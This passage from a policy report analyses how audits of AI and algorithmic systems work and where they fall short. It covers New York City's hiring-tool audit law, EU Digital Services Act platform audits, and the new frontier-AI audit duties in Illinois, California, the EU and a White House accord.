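Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases there were more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

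*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

Suppose the CV tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 180/1,500, or 0.12, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 500 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 2.27.

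When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. In the CV example, this would make 250 of the unknown applicants women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.72. Neither figure shows that the tools were unfair, but when a fifth of the applicants are missing, a published ratio of 0.90 is much weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

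The law allows auditors to use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when there are too few of those records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used randomly generated scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Auditors who used historical data could pool records from several employers, so readers often could not tell whether any of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

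### Enforcement and its review

The city relies largely on complaints to enforce the audit requirement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

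In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

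The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither shows how many other companies should have published audits.

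The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because it was missing most of the test complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm would presumably benefit from stricter enforcement.

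WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more aggressive investigations, including of automated decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated decision tools affect employees.

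### Why the law has produced so little

The evidence points to four explanations, which need different remedies.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Tools that only contribute to a human decision are often exempt | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Employer discretion | 23 of 26 employers said the law did not apply, and outsiders could not check | Make employers declare every tool they use |
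| Missing data | 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants | Make auditors report "insufficient evidence" above a set limit |
| Weak enforcement | Test complaints went astray, and the department overlooked problems in published audits | Inspect employers at random |

The law's narrow scope and the discretion it gives employers are separate problems. If the city widened the definition of covered tools but still let employers decide whether they met it, some would wrongly claim an exemption. Checking every claim under the current definition would reduce wrongful exemptions but leave many tools legally exempt. The Center for Democracy and Technology blames scope, writing that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. Wright and colleagues put more emphasis on discretion, though they want to reduce it partly by defining tools by their function.

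Missing data makes the published reports hard to trust, though it cannot explain why so few employers publish them. Better enforcement would not solve the missing-data problem unless the rules also limited how much data can be missing from an audit.

The size of each effect is unknown. The department could estimate it by choosing 200 employers at random and asking each to show which tools it uses and how. The shortage of reports would be much less worrying if 150 used no relevant tool, but weak enforcement would be the better explanation if 100 used tools that should have had an audit. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department has the power to investigate proactively but rarely uses it, whereas Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no such power.

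### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, TikTok and Wikipedia. Each provider pays for its own audit. The audits cover whole services, including the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and are closer to governance audits than to tests of a single model.

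The rules on independence are much more detailed than New York's. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions, so it can't lawfully refuse the way vendors refused New York's auditors.

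For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive if the company complied, positive with comments if it complied but could improve, or negative if it did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to adopt a report that sets out what it will do or explains why it will not follow a recommendation. The European Commission, in its delegated regulation on how to conduct these audits, calls them "an important tool" but only one of several sources of information for supervision.

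The duty to respond has a weak point. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the auditors state that they did not examine the company's implementation report and give no assurance about it. Readers can therefore see what X says it did about the recommendations, but need other evidence to confirm it. The audit report also makes X responsible for determining which obligations apply to it. New York gives employers similar discretion, but in the EU the Commission can overrule a platform.

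### What the opinions show

KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds and found that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%. Positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Yet Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

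These figures are compatible because a platform has many duties. If an auditor examined 30 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one negative conclusion would be 1 − 0.94^30, or 84%. An overall opinion that is nearly always negative does little to help a reader distinguish a platform with one late document from a platform that ignores illegal content, so the opinions on individual duties are more useful.

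Negative opinions may have fallen because platforms improved, because auditors became more lenient, or because the second round included four platforms that had not published an audit before. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, which suggests that they exclude duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If auditors declined to judge more of the difficult duties in the second year, the share of positive opinions could rise even if platforms had not improved.

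### Different auditors, the same duty

Two of the most important duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) note that these range from illegal content to effects on elections and gender-based violence, so an auditor has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a good assessment. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most first-round opinions on the two articles were positive, with or without comments, and that X was the only company to receive any negative ones.

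According to the DSA Observatory, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process, linked each risk to a remedy, and kept paperwork that met the law's formal requirements. These audits therefore had the usual weakness of governance audits that examine only documents.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that the compliance benchmarks disclosed in some audit reports came from the platforms themselves. The choice of benchmark matters even for simpler duties. Under Article 26(2), platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial and must show the declaration to other users. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* argues that the process should be easily accessible and highly visible. A platform with a tiny grey label could pass if the auditor checked only that the label existed, but fail if the auditor tested whether viewers noticed it.

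Auditors also differed in how they dealt with official investigations. In the first round, they issued four disclaimers on systemic risk, declining to give an opinion, for platforms that the Commission was investigating. Those auditors apparently saw an open investigation as a reason to withhold an opinion. X's auditor gave negative opinions even though the Commission was investigating X over the same duties.

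The auditors' share of the remaining variation is unknown. Each platform normally has one auditor a year, so a difference between two opinions could reflect the platforms, the auditors or the benchmarks. The Commission could find out by paying a second firm to audit a few of the same duties.

### Comparing auditors with the Commission

The obvious way to check these audits is to compare them with the Commission's findings, since the Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and impose large fines. The disclaimers make this difficult because auditors gave no judgement in some of the cases where the Commission suspects a breach, which are the cases where a comparison would be most useful. KPMG reports that the Commission's investigations were still limiting auditors' overall conclusions in the second round.

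The case of X comes closest to testing whether auditors' opinions are right, but it is a poor test. The Commission's first fine under the act, in December 2025, concerned X's paid "verified" badge, its public archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to data. These are separate from the systemic risk duties on which X's auditor had given negative opinions, so the fine neither confirms nor contradicts those opinions. For a fair comparison, the Commission would need to investigate a random sample of duties, including some on which auditors had given positive opinions. It mostly investigates where it already suspects a problem, so its investigations will reveal little about how often positive opinions are wrong.

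Auditors have a reasonable excuse for their disclaimers, because a company under investigation may follow legal advice not to discuss the matter, and an auditor may not want to pre-empt the regulator. But the auditor could still publish the evidence it gathered and list what the company withheld.

### Whether audits change conduct

Some of the best-known evidence that publishing an audit can change a company's behaviour comes from outside any legal regime. The face-classification audit that led providers to improve their models named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019. The three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The error rates for the same group were 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

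This suggests that being named had an effect, especially as the improvement was largest where the audit had been most critical. But the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so it is unclear whether they had improved too. The named companies also knew which test to improve on. A lower error rate on the same photographs does not guarantee a similar gain for customers, though some of the improvement probably carried over.

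New York's law has changed some behaviour, though perhaps not as the city intended. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Avoiding the software removes any bias it has, but the human recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased, and the law does not require an audit of them. Some auditors also told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them.

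It is hard to tell whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and many reports lacked the details needed to show whether the tool had changed, such as a version number.

For frontier AI, the largest count comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings and narrowed them down in stages:

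- 211 findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

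Companies may have fixed some of the faults counted in the 86% without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, so the figure is not the share of problems they ignored. Faults that developers fix before a release may never appear in a published report. But silent fixes would have to be very common for the result to be reassuring. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179, or 43%, would still have had no response. Publicly announced fixes may also fail, so some of the 25 findings with a proportionate response may still describe a real danger.

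Most of these evaluations carried no legal duty to respond, unlike the EU's platform audits. In the environmental audits in Gujarat, plants cut their pollution when accurate reports went to a regulator that could penalise them. The face-analysis companies faced no such regulator, but each had a simple number published beside its name. Either kind of pressure might work on AI companies, but a long technical report with no deadline for a response creates neither.

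### When a clean report protects a poor system

If companies can decide whether to publish, even accurate audits can give the public a misleading picture. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors said in interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of them get a ratio of at least 0.80, which passes. If 36 of those 40 publish their audits but only 6 of the other 60 do, 86% of the 42 published audits show a pass, compared with 40% of all 100.

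Companies can use favourable audit reports to claim more than the auditors tested. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit report showed all its results in green, although the audit used only test data. An employer could easily buy such a tool believing it was fair, and a rejected applicant might see no point in complaining. The audit would then have made a poor system harder to challenge than if nobody had audited it.

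Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting the reports centrally, which would stop employers from quietly deleting or overwriting them but would not reveal audits that an employer never submits. A better rule would make the auditor register each audit with the city when the employer signs the contract, before either knows the result. If the register listed 100 audits and the city had received only 42 reports, the city would know which employers to ask about the other 58.

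## Writing the legal duty for frontier developers

New York City let employers decide whether its law on auditing hiring tools covered them, and outsiders had no way to check. This problem should be easier to avoid with frontier developers, because there are few of them and most are well known. But lawmakers still have to decide who needs an audit and how often, what the auditor checks and may see, who reads the report, and what happens if the result is bad or a developer refuses an audit.

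Illinois, California and the European Union have made these choices in law, and the White House accord makes a few of them in a voluntary agreement.

| Choice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice, general models | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | No | For some systems | No, but signatories promise outside tests | No, but signatories promise an audit or evaluation |
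| Who is covered? | Developers with a model trained on over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | People who offer audits | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks | Six companies |
| When? | Every year from 2028 | Criteria for verifiers by 2028; registration of auditors from 2029 | Before sale and after a substantial change, from December 2027 or August 2028 | During risk assessment, with exceptions | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
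| Against what? | The act and the developer's own framework | Industry standards, where they exist | The AI Act's requirements | The systemic risks in the code | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who may audit? | A competent firm with no financial interest | Registered auditors; the state may also designate expert verifiers | A notified body | Qualified independent evaluators | Undefined |
| What access? | "All materials reasonably necessary" | No right of access | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | Adequate access for the tests | Undefined |
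| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The auditee | The provider; authorities learn of refusals | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad result or a refusal? | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | No penalty for the auditee | No certificate, so no lawful sale | Possible fines if the developer has broken the AI Act | No legal penalty |

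### Which instruments compel an audit

Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to commission a yearly audit of their own compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California and New York laws on frontier developers mostly require companies to assess their own risks and disclose the results (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

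California's two new laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but let developers decline an audit. Accounts of SB 813 differ, probably because legislators rewrote it several times. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission, as does the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers the January version. The final statute creates no commission and gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. It expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

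SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but sets no date for the first designation. These organisations are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Each designated organisation will report yearly on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found at the companies it assessed.

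According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside would probably not need to register, since the test doesn't assess internal controls.

California came closer to mandating audits in 2024. SB 1047, whose text LegiPlex reproduces, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

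The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment for only some high-risk AI systems. A notified body must assess AI in products such as medical devices if existing product rules require it. It must also assess certain biometric systems, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system, so the CV vendor could declare its tool compliant without outside review. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

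Developers of the most capable general models have had separate duties under the act since August 2025. They must test their models and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, but the act does not require an external audit. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to have independent evaluators test each such model. They are exempt if the model is similar to an already assessed model and at least as safe, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

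The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could qualify for it too easily by offering terms so poor that nobody applies. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models, which is different from checking whether the company keeps its promises.

### Whom the duty covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds are much clearer than New York's test of how much weight an employer gives a score. From 2027, covered developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement or pay $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so it should be easy to notice when a developer is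 missing.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, when the audits begin, and the law would not cover it. Even at a covered developer, the framework applies only to models above the threshold, so a dangerous model below it could go unaudited.

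The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities. The EU design seems better, because a number gives companies fair warning and an official can correct it when it goes out of date. From 2029, the agency that administers the Illinois act can use its annual reports to recommend changes, but legislators would have to pass them.

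### When the audit happens and what it checks

The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The act's duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on the same day. An auditor who began work that January would have almost no history of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, though developers that already publish frameworks under California's law will have older records. The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

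A new model does not trigger an audit either. A developer could finish an audit in March, release a far more capable model in April, and not hire another auditor until the following year. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments with the new model and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could report that it used none. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring an outside test before each major release, in addition to the yearly audit of the organisation.

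The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, and risks from models in internal use. The act does not specify how strict the thresholds should be, so a developer with weak promises could pass, as with any audit against a company's own criteria.

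Besides checking that the framework exists, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules, and must explain any material deviation. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has yet settled them for frontier AI.

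### Who may audit, and with what access

Illinois requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose a different one the following year.

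The act does not define "financial interest", which could soon cause trouble. If Accenture applied to audit Anthropic, a court might have to decide whether their joint investment in embedded evaluation gives either company an interest in the other.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. A firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the auditee in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor could accept a job there once the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

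Illinois entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" plainly includes documents, but it is less clear whether the auditor may also query the model, fine-tune it or interview staff in private. A developer that wanted a quick audit could argue that the law doesn't give the auditor that access.

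The AI Act is more specific about access for the systems that a notified body assesses. The body gets the training and test data where relevant. If it has tried all other reasonable ways to check the system and found them insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters. Lawmakers writing a duty for frontier developers could likewise list the kinds of access, so that the auditor does not have to negotiate each one.

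### Who sees the report, and what follows

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and material whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The report also names the people who worked on the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest, which outside evaluators' reports on frontier models have usually omitted.

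Under the act, state officials can request the report but see only the redacted copy. Another provision exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit rules give officials no clear right to demand one. The attorney general may therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious finding. Sending the attorney general the full report would fix this, and the existing exemption would keep it confidential.

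A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. But a developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework or fails to have the audit, and the attorney general could sue over either. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose very little money. The attorney general can't use the act to stop a release, and members of the public can't sue under it.

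The EU's penalties are larger. Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model that violates its obligations can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeated violation. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

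EU rules also make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. A provider applying to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies tell one another about refusals. In Illinois, a developer that expected a bad report could avoid publishing it by ending the contract before the auditor delivered it, because the duty to publish starts only on receipt. The developer would still need an audit that year, but the public might never hear about the first auditor. Registering each audit when the parties sign the contract would reveal that the developer had changed auditors, and would also help in New York.

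### The White House accord

The chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (xAI belongs to SpaceX, which is why later reports list SpaceX.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
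- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

This structure is sensible, and an auditor could turn to the board committee when managers ignore a finding. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

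The original text had no dates. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in early December with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force with no statutory authority. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

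None of the six appears to have announced an appointment under the accord by early December. Anthropic already has outside evaluators from METR in its offices, but it is unclear whether they would meet the requirement. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December commitment is to "hire" an auditor, and METR does not take money from developers.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It also lets the company decide what access the auditor gets and does not require publication. A company could apparently meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a two-week review of a single control, with a report that only its board would read.

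### Private verifiers or a public agency

Illinois and California both rely on private auditors, while the federal government has tried reviewing models itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 authorises the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can submit these models for government review before release, so that they have time to fix any flaws.

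The developers submit their models voluntarily, however, so the agency has much the same weakness as an auditor under the accord. A public assessor has power only if a law grants it. The European Commission can by law evaluate a general model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model.

The main argument for private auditors is that public agencies have too few specialists. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem to check what companies disclose. Two of that report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

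The main argument over AB 1405 was whether to regulate private auditors before standards existed. BABL AI, which sells AI audits and could gain from a recognised profession, announced its support in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, called the bill premature. Its witness told legislators that a registry without clear standards would promote questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal.

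The Chamber's objection has some force. To register, auditors must describe their methods and qualifications, but the state doesn't test their competence. The law requires a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but it also requires auditors to print their registration number on advertisements, where customers could easily mistake it for one. The registry does provide a place to report misconduct and a way to remove bad auditors, both of which New York lacks. Designation under SB 813 could be a better sign of competence if the agency writes demanding criteria.

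If a lawmaker wanted private firms to carry out the yearly audits and a public agency to repeat a few of them, the agency would need the right to see the full evidence. The Illinois law doesn't clearly give the state that right.

### Legal protection for audited companies

SB 813 began mainly as a bill about liability. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm from AI that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the immunity had been reduced to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had exercised reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

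Immunity would weaken the incentive to fix flaws that the verifier misses. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and fixing it costs $3 million. A developer that would have to pay for the harm has an expected loss of $5 million, so the fix is worth the money. With immunity, the developer would save $3 million by leaving the flaw alone. It would also have a stronger reason to hire a verifier that was unlikely to notice such flaws.

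The presumption would have done less damage. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway, so the presumption would mostly have made a difficult case somewhat harder. In return, developers would have had a reason to volunteer for audits. Without some reward, a company that commissions an audit pays for the work and may create a written record of its own failures.

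The final law offers neither protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a clean audit to show that it had been careful, and a claimant could use a critical one to show that the developer knew about the fault. This seems fair to both sides, though it may discourage some companies from commissioning voluntary audits. Illinois doesn't need to offer companies an incentive, because its audit is compulsory. Its act also leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

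### Costs for small developers

Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford assurance, and wants expectations to match the risk. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lowest level of frontier audit might cost up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but 6% for one with $10 million. The threshold removes most of this problem by exempting small companies.

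Illinois exempts frontier developers with low revenue from audits, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A new laboratory might raise $2 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and earn almost nothing in its first year. Illinois would not require an audit of it, although the $600,000 cost would be a tiny part of its budget. Spending on training would be a better test, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can almost certainly pay for an auditor.

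When a smaller firm needs an outside assessment, the AI Act requires notified bodies to take the firm's size into account in setting fees. The code of practice lets small signatories ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators. Both measures reduce the burden on small firms without exempting their dangerous models.

### State or federal rules

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws.

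California and Illinois have both tried to spare developers duplicate audits. California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements, where practicable. Illinois goes further by letting a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act.

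No federal rule yet requires such an audit. The accord can't require one either because it is voluntary, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that and included an audit duty as strict as Illinois's, developers could satisfy both laws with a single audit. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own audit duty, it would abolish the only mandatory annual audit of frontier developers, possibly before anyone had carried one out.
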